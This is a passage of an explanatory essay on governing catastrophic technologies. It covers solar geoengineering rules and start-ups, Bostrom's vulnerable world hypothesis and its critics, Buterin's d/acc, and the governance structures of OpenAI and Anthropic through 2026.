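Governments have not agreed on even a modest first step. In December 2023, Switzerland and Monaco proposed a resolution at the UN Environment Assembly, the world's main forum for environment ministers. Under the resolution, according to the newspaper Dawn, a group of experts would report on SRM's uses, risks and ethics. Biermann and Gupta write that the first discussions showed that consensus was far off.

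After days of talks in Nairobi, the draft resolution asked only for options for a public register of who was doing what on SRM, the former UN climate official Janos Pasztor reported at the time (Pasztor (2024), in *UNEA6 fails to adopt SRM resolution*). Delegates still withdrew it at the end of February 2024. Some opponents worried about health and the environment, and others that SRM would let big polluters avoid responsibility. A register is about the mildest form of verification, so its failure is a bad sign for anything like Weitzman's assembly. At the next UN Environment Assembly, in December 2025, nobody proposed a resolution on SRM.

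Interest has grown since then, mostly in private. In September 2026 a former UN official, Cynthia Scharf, said that policymakers in the United States and the European Union were considering the technology but weren't ready to say so publicly (Hiar (2026), in *Behind closed doors, the politics of solar geoengineering are shifting*). That month a scientist told a meeting in New York that solar geoengineering had no "showstopper" risks, according to *Solar geoengineering has no ‘showstopper’ risks, scientist tells New York panel* (2026). Researchers, advocates and funders then met privately in Iceland, as Heatmap reported in *Geoengineering’s Closed-Door Coming-Out Party in Iceland* (2026). Lazard (2026), in *Planetary Power*, sees states and companies increasingly pursuing geoengineering for strategic advantage while the rules lag behind. On 22 November the UN climate conference in Antalya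 ended without agreeing on its main decision, which won't reduce the appeal of a quick way to cool the planet.

### State bans in America

In the United States, the strictest rules have come from state legislatures. Tennessee banned solar geoengineering in 2024, and Florida and Louisiana followed in 2025. *The Case Against Blanket Bans* (Hester and Segall, 2026) counts 133 bills against solar geoengineering or weather modification in 38 states since 2023. According to the Federation of American Scientists, legislators in 29 states introduced 70 bills in the 2026 session, and only one became law.

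Many of these bills stem partly from the false belief that aircraft trails contain chemicals that the government sprays on people. Florida's law makes some geoengineering and weather modification a felony, with fines of up to $100,000, and requires public airports to file monthly reports on aircraft that might carry the equipment. Hester and Segall report that the law has turned up no violations, because nobody had been doing what it forbids. The law also can't keep Florida's climate as it is, because droplets released elsewhere would still reach the sky over Florida.

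Hester and Segall propose that states issue permits instead. Small studies could go ahead, but large releases without a permit would be illegal. The public could see every application. In November 2026, the Federation of American Scientists' *Climate Permitting Works* reported that Alaska was moving from a ban towards this kind of oversight.

The US federal government has little power over solar geoengineering. A 1972 law requires people who modify the weather to report it to the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, but the agency can't stop them. In February 2026, government auditors estimated that 78% of the initial reports contained at least one error.

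### Make Sunsets and Stardust

Make Sunsets is one of two start-ups that have tested how much a private company can do. It sells "cooling credits" and launches balloons filled with sulphur dioxide. It began in Mexico in 2022 and moved to Nevada and California after the Mexican government announced a ban in 2023. The US Environmental Protection Agency demanded information from the company in April 2025, but the launches continued until at least February 2026.

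Make Sunsets told the agency it had released about 0.1 tons of sulphur dioxide. Pinatubo released around 15 million tons, so the company's releases are far too small to change the climate, but it has shown that a company can start without asking anyone's permission. Harvard researchers spent nine years preparing a small balloon experiment and gave up in 2024, after opposition from Indigenous and environmental groups, without releasing any particles.

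Stardust Solutions, an American-Israeli company, has more money and bigger plans. It announced in October 2025 that it had raised $60 million. Young (2026), in *Stardust has raised $75m to develop sunlight-reflecting particles*, puts the total at $75 million. The company is developing its own reflective particles and wants to sell to governments. Critics object to its lack of transparency, and Poulin could not establish whether it had run or would run outdoor tests.

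$75 million would pay for only a few days of an $8 billion-a-year programme. A company could start cooling the planet only if a government hired it or at least allowed its flights. But if governments came to rely on particles that only Stardust could make, they would also depend on the company to prevent termination shock.

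## Bostrom's proposal for universal surveillance and global governance

Weitzman designed his assembly for one technology that people already understood. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom asked what it would take to govern any dangerous technology, including those nobody has invented yet.

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey (moderately harmful or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Nobody can put a ball back. He thinks humanity has avoided a black one through luck, since it hasn't been especially careful.

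### Easy nukes

The consultants who planned the control of atomic energy in 1946 relied on uranium being rare. Bostrom imagines that physics had instead allowed anyone to cause a nuclear explosion by sending an electric current through a metal object between two sheets of glass. In his story, Leo Szilard, the physicist who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, discovers this method and wants his colleagues to stop publishing. Few will listen unless he tells them why, but telling them would spread the secret.

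If Szilard persuaded the American government to ban nuclear physics outside secure laboratories, the dismissed physicists would wonder why, and some would work it out. Scientists abroad would make the same discovery on their own. Governments could then confiscate glass and batteries, but people would hide some and officials would miss others. Bostrom expects that extortionists, nihilists and people who were just curious would destroy many cities. The survivors would live without glass or electricity, among paid informers and frequent police raids.

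Bostrom calls this the optimistic scenario. In the pessimistic one, factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons until the destruction leaves nobody able to build another bomb.

### The hypothesis

Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world sufficiently leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". That condition has three features:

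- Limited preventive policing: states can't watch people closely enough to make it virtually impossible for an individual or small group to do something illegal, even if more than 99% of the population strongly opposes it.
- Limited global governance: the world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, particularly when states believe their vital security is at stake.
- Diverse motives: many people and states act largely out of self-interest, and a few would destroy civilization even at a high cost to themselves. Bostrom calls these few the "apocalyptic residual".

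Bostrom defines devastation as an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's people, or a drop in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade. Today 15% would be about 1.2 billion people. As a share of the population, that is more than twice the combined toll of both world wars and the 1918 flu. He set the threshold below extinction because he wanted to know when the harm would outweigh reasonable objections to drastic measures.

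He describes four kinds of vulnerability:

| Source of the danger | Bostrom's example | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Mass destruction becomes easy (Type 1) | Easy nukes | Individuals destroy hundreds of cities |
| Powerful actors gain from attacking (Type 2a) | Safe first strike | Rivals can find each other's missile submarines, so whoever attacks first survives almost unharmed |
| Many people gain from doing a little harm (Type 2b) | Worse global warming | The climate is far more sensitive to emissions, and the world warms by 15 or 20 °C |
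| A technology carries a hidden risk of accident (Type 0) | Surprising strangelets | A physics experiment turns ordinary matter into "strange matter" and destroys the planet |

Physicists give the last example a negligible chance of happening, but their calculations can be wrong. Before the Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954, American scientists predicted an explosion of 6 megatons. The actual explosion was 15 megatons, because they had wrongly assumed that one of the two kinds of lithium in the bomb would contribute nothing.

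### Why milder remedies fall short

Bostrom thinks several milder measures would help against some black balls, but none would work against all of them. Secrecy fails once other scientists make the same discovery. Restricting materials fails if the ingredients are everywhere, as in the "easy nukes" scenario. Threats of punishment don't stop people who are willing to die, and one developer's caution achieves little if less careful developers follow.

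Bostrom thinks stopping all invention would itself be a catastrophe. He instead favours "differential technological development", which means slowing down dangerous technologies, such as cheaper ways to enrich uranium, and speeding up protective ones. This gives the world more time, but it doesn't solve the problem if destruction always remains easier than protection.

Two general remedies remain. Extremely effective preventive policing would stop individuals and small groups, and strong global governance would stop states.

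### The High-tech Panopticon

Bostrom illustrates preventive policing with a system he calls the High-tech Panopticon, after an eighteenth-century design for a prison in which a guard could watch any inmate at any time. Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in several directions. AI interprets the recordings in real time. If it detects something suspicious, a "freedom officer" at a monitoring station watches the feed and may question the wearer or send a drone or the police. People may take off the tag only in places with enough sensors of their own. Software blurs intimate body parts, and both AI and human overseers watch the officers for abuse. Bostrom chose the Orwellian name as a reminder of how people could use such a system.

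Bostrom calculates that if the price of the system fell to about $140 per person per year, monitoring everyone would take less than 1% of world output. For 8 billion people, that is about $1.1 trillion a year. People often quote the $140 as the system's cost, but he uses it only as a hypothetical price. He thinks the system would probably save money at that price, because it could nearly eliminate many crimes.

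The surveillance would have to be extraordinarily reliable. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual, which would be at least 8,000 people. If each of them makes one attempt and devastation takes 300 ruined cities, the police have to stop more than 96% of the attempts. If a single release of a pathogen is enough, each attempt can have at most about a 1 in 76,000 chance of getting past the police for them to have a 90% chance of stopping them all.

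False alarms would be a problem too. Bostrom expects that after easy nukes had destroyed a few great cities, the public would strongly support locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. With 8,000 plotters, that ratio would mean 800,000 innocent prisoners.

### Why policing would not be enough

A government that controlled its own population perfectly could still start a nuclear war. Bostrom notes that better domestic control may even have made wars worse, since the bloodiest ones depended on modern states' ability to tax, conscript and spread propaganda.

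A single reluctant country could also defeat the system. If one person could cause a pandemic that killed billions, every state would have to monitor its citizens or find some equally reliable safeguard. Bostrom compares a state that refused, even on the grounds that its constitution protected privacy, to a failed state that shelters pirates. A global institution could compel the refusing state to comply. The same institution could abolish nuclear weapons, or keep an arsenal of its own in case someone cheated.

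Bostrom adds that, as far as this argument goes, a superpower strong enough to impose a solution on everyone else would do just as well. This is a serious limitation, because the argument gives a reason for somebody to hold overwhelming power but no reason to choose a holder whom others can restrain.

Bostrom also doubts that governments could act in time if they waited until the danger was clear. A treaty can take decades, while a blogger might need only days to explain how anyone could turn a newly published laboratory result into a weapon. One option is to build the surveillance system in advance and leave it mostly unused. He acknowledges that this would create "turnkey totalitarianism", since someone could later use the system to impose totalitarian rule. Possible safeguards include requiring several independent parties to consent before the system could operate and showing officials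 only the information they need. He leaves open how likely this is to work in practice.

### What Bostrom claims

Bostrom's case for surveillance and global governance depends on whether the hypothesis is true. He calls this "an open question", though he thinks it would be unreasonable to feel confident that the hypothesis is false. If it is true, the protection these measures offer is a considerable reason to support them, and the strength of that reason is roughly proportional to the probability of the hypothesis. He does not say whether the reasons against them are stronger.

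Bostrom suggests starting with narrower measures, such as checking the backgrounds of laboratory staff and having a few closely monitored suppliers make DNA instead of letting anyone own a synthesis machine. The American screening policy of November 2026 is a partial step toward the second measure, since it restricts synthesis machines without banning them.

Bostrom describes the main dangers of his two general remedies only briefly because he considers them well known. Surveillance could protect despots from rebellion, and it could let a dominant ideology or an intolerant majority control every part of life. If a harmful ideology or interest group captured a world government, political progress might end for good, because the regime might never let anyone try an alternative.

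### A despotism that nobody can replace

A world government would face no foreign armies, and its subjects would have no neighbouring countries to show them that people could live better. Universal surveillance would also make rebellion very difficult.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes two ways in which rapid technological growth could produce such a government. One country or coalition might become much more powerful than the rest of the world combined, or the major powers might agree to stronger global institutions to manage the dangers. A world constitution could last for an extremely long time with no rival states and with AI helping to entrench it. Surveillance could also expose bioterrorists and groups plotting a coup, as the paper points out, but it protects whoever is in power, good or bad.

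The two disasters also differ in how easily people could recover from them. Civilization could probably rebuild after losing 15% of its people, while a permanent despotism would by definition never end. Suppose that surveillance and world government would prevent devastation with probability d, but add a chance t of permanent despotism, which is w times as bad. They are then worth having only if:

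d > w × t

Caplan guesses that t is about 25% in a world with only one country. If despotism and devastation are equally bad, the system is worthwhile only if it has more than a 25% chance of preventing devastation. If despotism is four times as bad, the system is worthwhile only if devastation is almost certain without it. Bostrom's hypothesis describes a world where it is, so the case for the system depends heavily on whether the hypothesis is true. The case is stronger for dangers that could cause extinction, which would also be permanent.

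### Whether small groups are getting more dangerous

The economist Robin Hanson responded to a draft of the paper in November 2018, in a blog post also called *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. He had yet to see a data series showing that guns, germs, planes or hacking let ever smaller groups do ever more damage, as people often warn. He quoted the technology writer Kevin Kelly, who claimed in 2012 that a person working alone can't kill more people now than 2,000 years ago. He also quoted the researcher Anders Sandberg, who had compared weapons and found that nuclear weapons and AK-47 rifles were about equally lethal per dollar, and that the heavier weapons needed large support teams.

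This is a good reason to doubt a gradual increase, but Bostrom's hypothesis requires only one sudden discovery. No one would have predicted Hiroshima from a chart of the power of explosives up to 1944. Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, recalls that Admiral William Leahy, who had taught physics and chemistry, insisted "as an expert in explosives" that the atomic bomb would never go off.

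A long run of safe inventions is also weaker evidence of future safety than it seems. Suppose people have made 100 million inventions without drawing a black ball, and that each had the same small chance of being one. We could be 95% confident that this chance is below about 3 in 100 million. But if it were 3 in 100 million, the next 100 million inventions would have a 95% chance of including a black ball.

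Hanson's other objection is harder to answer. He fears that extreme scenarios make bad policy, just as lawyers say that bad cases make bad law. Some extreme scenarios favour more government and others favour less, and it may be very hard to weigh them against each other. Bostrom examines the first kind in detail but gives the second only a few paragraphs.

### When the state is the danger

Other critics argue that powerful states are a leading source of catastrophe. The famine during Mao's Great Leap Forward killed tens of millions of people, around 1% of the world's population at the time. That is far below Bostrom's threshold, but Mao ruled only one country, and a global government could do harm on a larger scale.

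A world surveillance state would have to stay in power to do its job. It would therefore have reasons to crush dissent, hold back inventions that might strengthen a challenger, and develop dangerous weapons for its own use. A government with the power to solve a problem may also still fail to solve it. Many governments could tax pollution but subsidise fossil fuels instead, because the people who benefit from the subsidies are well organised.

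The Soviet biological weapons programme is evidence for these critics' view. The Soviet government watched its citizens closely, but the threat came from the government itself. Making everyone wear a camera around their neck would not have stopped Biopreparat's scientists, because they were following orders.

Bostrom could accept most of this, since he names many of the same dangers. If nuclear weapons were easy to make, a country with weak policing would lose cities however decent its government was. The criticisms are stronger against his claim that policing and global governance together would be "sufficient to stabilize most vulnerabilities", which is true only if the people who run the system don't become the danger. He raises this possibility himself in a footnote, where he says rulers with AI police and robot workers could kill much of their population without fearing revolt or economic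 collapse. He thinks they would usually have less motive to do so, because the same technology would keep them rich and secure.

### Mapping inventions and studying destroyers

In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, the astronomer Ćirković proposes two measures that don't need a police state. He presents them as additions to Bostrom's ideas.

One approach is to map possible technologies in advance, like the "tech trees" in strategy games that show which inventions lead to which others. Researchers could then look for black balls before anyone invents them. Ćirković compares these researchers to car mechanics, who can tell which parts are likely to fail without a full description of every part.

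Such a map would help most with technologies that are close to existing ones. Nobody could have mapped the nuclear chain reaction before physicists knew that the atom had a nucleus. A good map would also help people looking for dangerous technologies, just as a complete catalogue of asteroids would help someone looking for one to steer into Earth, so somebody would have to decide who could see the map.

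Ćirković also proposes studying what makes people want to destroy civilization. In Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, the astrophysicist Ye Wenjie sees Red Guards beat her father to death during China's Cultural Revolution, and later invites aliens to invade Earth. Ćirković suggests that totalitarianism radicalises a significant share of the apocalyptic residual. If so, heavy surveillance could create more of the people it is supposed to catch.

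The idea is plausible, but a novel is weak evidence for it. Even in the book, Ye's main ally is an American billionaire who has embraced radical environmentalism. Aum Shinrikyo, the cult that released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995, developed in a democracy.

Reducing the number of would-be destroyers might also help less than one would expect. Bostrom estimates that halving it would cut the risk from technologies like easy nukes by only 5 or 10%. Nobody knows how many attackers it would take to devastate civilization. It might be one or thousands, and halving the number of would-be destroyers helps only if the number needed lies between the new total and the old one. If the number needed could fall anywhere across four powers of ten, each equally likely, a factor of two covers about 0.3 of a power of ten, or 7.5% of the range. Ćirković answers that even a partial reduction would gain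 time.

### Defensive technology without a central holder

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, wants to protect people without giving anyone the power to watch them all. He set out his approach in an essay, *My techno-optimism*, which Fortune (2023) described as a response to a manifesto by the investor Marc Andreessen. *d/acc* (Buterin, 2025) develops the approach further. The name stands for "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration", which means speeding up technologies that make defence easier than attack, as long as they don't give central authorities more power.

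Buterin illustrates the idea with an imaginary epidemic in 2042. Buildings filter their air, people carry pocket devices that detect the virus, and any modern medical facility can make a vaccine from open-source instructions. About 60% of people put on a mask when the device beeps and stay at home if they test positive, and the epidemic is over in two months.

No single defence has to be very good for this to work. Suppose each infected person would normally infect three others. If filters prevent 45% of infections, that number falls to 1.65. If masks and staying at home prevent 45% of the rest, it falls to about 0.9, and the epidemic shrinks. These percentages are invented. The method doesn't require anyone to find out who released the virus, and it also works against natural diseases.

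Buterin quotes Bostrom's description of the freedom tag and objects that central authorities are often the source of the risk. He argues that government-funded research may have caused the Covid pandemic and that the WHO took years to acknowledge that the virus was airborne. He also thinks that when attack is easier than defence, someone is likely to pose as a protector and stay in power permanently. Good defences would give people less reason to accept such a protector.

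Nielsen gives some support to this approach. He uses the term "recipe for ruin" for simple instructions that an ordinary person or small group could cheaply follow to do catastrophic damage. Whether something is such a recipe depends partly on what people have already built. A pathogen that would devastate one population may not harm an immune one, and a missile is less dangerous if an effective shield was built first.

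### Where no defence exists

Some recipes might remain deadly no matter what people had built. Nielsen calls these "dominant recipes for ruin". His clearest example is a cheap way to make a large black hole on the Earth's surface, which he considers logically possible but implausible. He is more worried about tiny self-replicating machines that are easy to make and hard to stop. The only protection would probably be to suppress the research that leads to them, which d/acc can't do.

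Buterin doesn't claim that d/acc is enough in every case. The objection he found most compelling was that superintelligence might arrive before the defences are ready. His first answer is legal liability for those who use, supply or develop AI. Liability would perhaps also extend to the owners of equipment that an AI hacks, which would encourage them to secure it.

If that were too weak, he would support a "soft pause" that could cut the world's computing power by 90 to 99% for one or two years. Industrial AI chips would work only if three international bodies, at least one with no military ties, signed an authorisation every week. Each signature would cover every chip in the world, so a government could not exempt its own army.

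This is a limited form of global governance. The three bodies could stop everyone's chips, but they couldn't favour one country or spy on anybody. But because the chips need all three signatures, any one body could shut them down, and a government that captured that body could threaten to do so. The pause would also become less useful with time. Buterin expects whatever needs a supercomputer today will probably run on a laptop five years later, and he doesn't want to put kill switches in laptops. He calls both measures temporary stopgaps.

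*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* lists a version of Bostrom's problem among its open research questions, asking how little intervention in other countries would keep the world stable. It gives AI-enabled surveillance as an example, and suggests that after a successful American project, people could leave the question to a superintelligent AI. That would give the decision to whoever controlled the AI, or to the AI itself.

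How much surveillance is needed depends heavily on what a recipe requires. Inspectors can watch the machines and the suppliers if it needs a rare machine or a DNA order, but they would have to watch everyone if it needs only glass, metal and a battery.

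## OpenAI and the argument that a friendly actor should build first

The self-replicating machines that worry Nielsen became famous through *Engines of Creation* (1986), by the engineer K. Eric Drexler. He expected people to make "assemblers", machines that would build things molecule by molecule, including copies of themselves. Nobody has built one yet. Drexler thought that assemblers could make goods and medicine very cheap, but that a hostile or badly designed replicator might multiply until it destroyed most life on Earth. He also feared that a state could use assemblers to build a decisive military force very quickly, and that it would no longer need its people as workers or soldiers.

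Drexler considered several ways of stopping the technology and found none of them good enough. A ban in one country would let others take the lead. A worldwide ban would need inspectors who could find work in small laboratories, and imposing one by force could mean a world war. Since he expected someone to build assemblers eventually, he wanted cooperating democracies to build them first. This "leading force" would then use its lead to build "active shields", defensive machines that would hunt down dangerous replicators much as white blood cells hunt germs.

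### Joy's case for giving up the research

Bill Joy, chief scientist at the computer company Sun Microsystems, came to the opposite conclusion. In *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000), he warned that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology could make humans an endangered species. These technologies might require only knowledge, without the rare materials or large plants that nuclear weapons need. He proposed relinquishment, or giving up research that is too dangerous. Dixon, in *Manifest Technology*, describes this as a voluntary step that Joy wanted the public to discuss.

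Joy thought Drexler's shield was itself too dangerous to build, because it might attack living things, as an immune system sometimes attacks the body. Sagan and Ostro had raised a similar objection to asteroid deflection.

His main precedent was biological weapons, which the United States had renounced before signing the treaty that banned them. He hoped scientists would adopt a code of ethics and report colleagues who broke it. But the Soviet Union signed the same treaty and still ran its weapons programme for years before Pasechnik defected. The precedent therefore shows that one country can give up a weapon, but not that its rivals will.

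*Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000), a reply published a month later, called Joy's thoughts on relinquishment unrealistic. Relinquishment does have to work nearly everywhere. Drexler's plan can start with just one capable and trustworthy group, but it requires far more of that group.

### What the leading-force argument assumes

The leading-force argument works only if someone will build the technology whatever the friendly actor does, the friendly actor can stay ahead long enough to build defences, and that actor will still deserve trust when it has the most power.

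If each of these had an 80% chance of being true, given that the ones before it were, the chance that all three are true would be only about 50%. Being wrong can also do harm. If nobody else would have built the technology, the friendly actor creates the danger it wanted to prevent. If it can't keep its lead, it only adds another competitor to a race.

### Why OpenAI's founders wanted to be first

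OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, began with a version of this argument. On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman, now its chief executive, told Elon Musk in an email that humanity almost certainly couldn't be stopped from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first". The email appears in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*.

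Altman, Musk and others announced OpenAI as a non-profit that December. They feared that Google's AI company DeepMind, under Demis Hassabis, would be first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Two other founders, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, later wrote to Musk that OpenAI's goal was to make the future good and "avoid an AGI dictatorship".

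In 2017, while building an AI to play the video game Dota, OpenAI's founders realised how much computing power they would need. In a timeline OpenAI has published, Sutskever estimates that AGI would take less than $10 billion in hardware. That was still far more than they could expect from donations, so they discussed setting up a company that could take investors' money.

The founders' talks broke down over who would have control. At the 2026 trial of Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Altman testified that Musk had at first suggested taking 90% of the equity (CP24, 2026). According to Altman's testimony in Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026), Musk said he wanted control only in the early days but wouldn't sign a contract saying so. When the other founders asked what would happen to his control when he died, Musk said that perhaps he should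 pass it to his children.

Altman was defending himself in court, so he had reason to make Musk look bad. But Brockman and Sutskever had written much the same thing nine years earlier. In an email to Musk titled "Honest Thoughts", quoted in ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil*, they warned that the proposed structure could leave him with "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". They thought it was a bad idea to create a structure in which he could become a dictator if he chose to, when they could create one that prevented it. In Arnet's terms, they wanted the power not to exist, rather than to rely on Musk's self-restraint.

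They didn't fully trust Altman either. In a message from the same day, quoted in Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust*, they asked him whether AGI was really his main motivation and how it connected to his "political goals". Musk replied to the group that he had had enough. In messages collected in Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI*, he wrote that they could start something on their own or continue as a non-profit, and that he would stop funding them until they made a firm commitment to stay.

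These people knew each other well, agreed about the danger and wanted to prevent the same outcome, but they couldn't agree on which of them to trust, and the public probably couldn't have judged better.

### The verdict in Musk v. OpenAI

Musk, who now owns the rival company xAI, left OpenAI's board in 2018 and sued in 2024, accusing Altman, Brockman and the company of betraying the non-profit's mission. He testified that he had supported having a for-profit entity, but that Altman and Brockman had let it overshadow the charity and had enriched themselves (KTVU, *Live updates*, 2026). Altman said Musk had left because he lost faith in OpenAI's prospects, and pointed to a December 2018 email in which Musk wrote that OpenAI had no chance of mattering against DeepMind without drastic changes (Quartz, 2026).

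Fortune (2026) reported that Musk wanted the court to unwind OpenAI's for-profit structure and redirect $150 billion in damages to a charitable trust. On 18 May 2026, after a three-week trial, an advisory jury took about two hours to find that he had sued too late. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that the judge accepted the finding and dismissed his claims. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI wins courtroom battle as jury rejects Musk lawsuit* points out that the case therefore ended before anyone ruled on whether the founders had broken their promises. Musk said he would appeal.

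Musk's lawyers spent much of the trial attacking Altman's honesty, using testimony from former colleagues, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). Altman told the court that the founders hadn't wanted any one person to control AGI, "no matter how good their intents are" (Fortune, 2026). That is a good principle, and OpenAI tried to apply it to itself in several ways.

### The non-profit board and the profit cap

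In 2019 OpenAI set up a for-profit subsidiary controlled by the non-profit's board. The directors had a duty to the mission but no duty to make money for investors, so they could in theory reject a profitable plan that was too dangerous. But they depended on parties with other interests. Microsoft supplied much of the money and computing power, and employees held stakes that gained value as the company did.

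The profit cap was supposed to limit how much investors could gain if AGI made OpenAI enormously rich. The first investors could receive at most 100 times what they had put in, and the non-profit would get anything above the caps. OpenAI abandoned the cap when it restructured in October 2025. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received 26% of the company and a right to more shares if their price rose enough.

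If investors had put in $50 billion, all with returns capped at 100 times their investment, they would receive the first $5 trillion of any payout. This example ignores employees' stakes and the foundation's right to extra shares.

| Total paid out over the company's life | Non-profit's share under the cap | Non-profit's share at 26% |
|---|---|---|
| $1 trillion | Nothing | $260 billion |
| $6.8 trillion | $1.8 trillion | $1.8 trillion |
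| $20 trillion | $15 trillion | $5.2 trillion |

The foundation does better under the new arrangement unless OpenAI becomes richer than any company in history. But the founders designed the cap for that case, and the new arrangement would then give most of the money to investors and staff. The actual caps varied between investors, so the foundation could have done better under the old arrangement at a lower level of wealth than this.

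### The promise to help a rival

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI said it would stop competing with another project and start helping it if that project shared OpenAI's values, took safety seriously and came close to building AGI first. The commitment was meant to prevent a race that left no time for safety. The typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years.

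This promise was unusual because it meant OpenAI could achieve its mission even if a rival built the technology first. But OpenAI itself would decide whether a rival was close enough and careful enough, and it had a strong commercial incentive to say no. By 2026 several companies were talking openly about building AI that could improve itself, and OpenAI was still competing with all of them.

### The board fires Altman

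On 17 November 2023 the board used its strongest power and removed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. He returned four days later, after a revolt by employees and heavy pressure from investors (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?*). Most of the directors who had fired him soon left the board. An independent review later concluded that a breakdown in trust, not concerns about AI safety, had led to the firing.

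The directors had the legal right to fire Sam Altman. But more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and Microsoft had offered them jobs. If they had left, the board would have controlled a company with hardly any staff, while Microsoft could have rebuilt much of it under Altman.

The board's defenders could plausibly say that it explained itself badly and that a better-prepared board might have won, since Altman testified that the directors gave him little justification. But the staff also had money at stake, because a sale of employee shares at a valuation of about $86 billion was pending that month. Hadshar hopes that rulers will have to keep caring about people as long as they need willing workers, but at OpenAI the workers protected the chief executive from the board that was supposed to check him.

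### The 2025 restructuring

OpenAI at first planned to weaken the non-profit's control, which would have made it easier to raise money. After objections from state officials and others, it kept the non-profit in charge. In October 2025 the business became a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose against investors' profits.

According to Stokel-Walker, an agreement with California's attorney general lets the foundation appoint and remove every director of the business. The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt the release of a model even if it meets the company's safety thresholds. The 2023 board had no power this precise short of firing someone, and the committee could use it without starting a fight over who runs the company.

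Altman or someone he designates still ordinarily decides whether a model is safe enough to release. Many of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board. Ellen Aprill, an expert on non-profit law, told Stokel-Walker that in their position "it’s hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". OpenAI has tried to reduce this problem. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, serves only on the foundation's board, and in September 2026 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano became a director of the foundation and a non-voting observer on the company's board.

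The money at stake has also grown. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI avoided a costly court loss to Elon Musk* (2026) put OpenAI's value at $852 billion, about ten times its valuation in the 2023 share sale.

### Anthropic and its trust

Some of OpenAI's staff had lost confidence in the company well before 2023. Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela and five others left to found Anthropic in 2021 because they wanted a company that put more weight on safety. Musk started xAI in 2023. Sutskever, who had helped fire Altman, founded his own company in 2024, and Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, founded another in 2025.

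The leading-force argument has a serious problem, because anyone who distrusts the leader can use the same argument to justify starting a rival. A group founded to win the race safely therefore ends up adding competitors. Altman distrusted Google, and Anthropic's founders distrusted OpenAI. Each new company also made it more likely that someone would build the technology anyway. Drexler had imagined democracies cooperating, which would have avoided at least some of this competition.

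Anthropic's main safeguard is its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which should have five trustees with no financial interest in the company. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document it filed before selling shares to the public, says the trust can elect and remove a majority of the board. A company owned by the seven founders has 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the other directors, so outside shareholders can't take control by buying shares.

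| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the directors | The foundation chooses all of them | The trust chooses four of seven, and the founders control the vote on the other three |
| Who can halt a release | The foundation's safety committee | The filing doesn't make this clear |
| Main doubt about independence | Many directors sit on both boards | The founders helped choose the first trustees |

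Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. Kevin Frazier, a law professor, called the arrangement "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals" in an interview with Stokel-Walker.

Even the trust's majority on the board has been less solid than it sounds. loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, noted in October that one of the trust's four board seats was vacant. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders, with Amodei, the chief executive, able to break a tie between them. The agreement governing the trust was also secret, which made it hard for outsiders to know how someone might dissolve the trust.

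The trust isn't necessarily the final authority either. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the filing, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule it. He expects the founders to run Anthropic until enough of them leave, when the trust would take over. He also thinks the trust looks more like a body for good corporate governance than for AI safety.

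KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that, under the filing, Anthropic's board will split into three groups with staggered three-year terms after the founders leave, so a hostile buyer couldn't replace every director at once. This protects the mission from investors, but it would also make it harder for them to replace a bad board. In the meantime, Anthropic is using an exemption from stock-exchange rules to put Daniela Amodei, its president, on the committee that nominates directors.

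### The stock-market listing

On 18 November 2026 Anthropic priced an offering of 980 million shares at $83 each, according to Anthropic (2026). About 956 million came from the company and the rest from existing shareholders. Trading began the next day. *Anthropic IPO is largest in history, overtaking SpaceX* (Combs, 2026) put the company's value at $1.5 trillion. *Fourteen to One* (Herbst, 2026) reports that the sale raised $81.3 billion and that the stakes of about 5,300 founders and employees were worth $433 billion at the end of the first day. That is an average of more than $80 million each, though the founders own far more than most.

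The founders' special share has no financial value, and the trust's shares pay it nothing. But the people who together can overrule the trust now have a fortune that depends on the share price. If the trustees delayed a model and the price fell, they would face the group that defeated OpenAI's board in 2023, with much more money at stake. As far as outsiders know, the trustees have not yet faced such a conflict.

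The listing also has some advantages for oversight. Aprill complains that companies like OpenAI don't have to publish much about how they run themselves, whereas a listed company has to tell investors about its risks. Anthropic warned investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, and outsiders can now hold the company to that warning.

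*Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) describes a bitter split between the company and the safety movement that helped create it.

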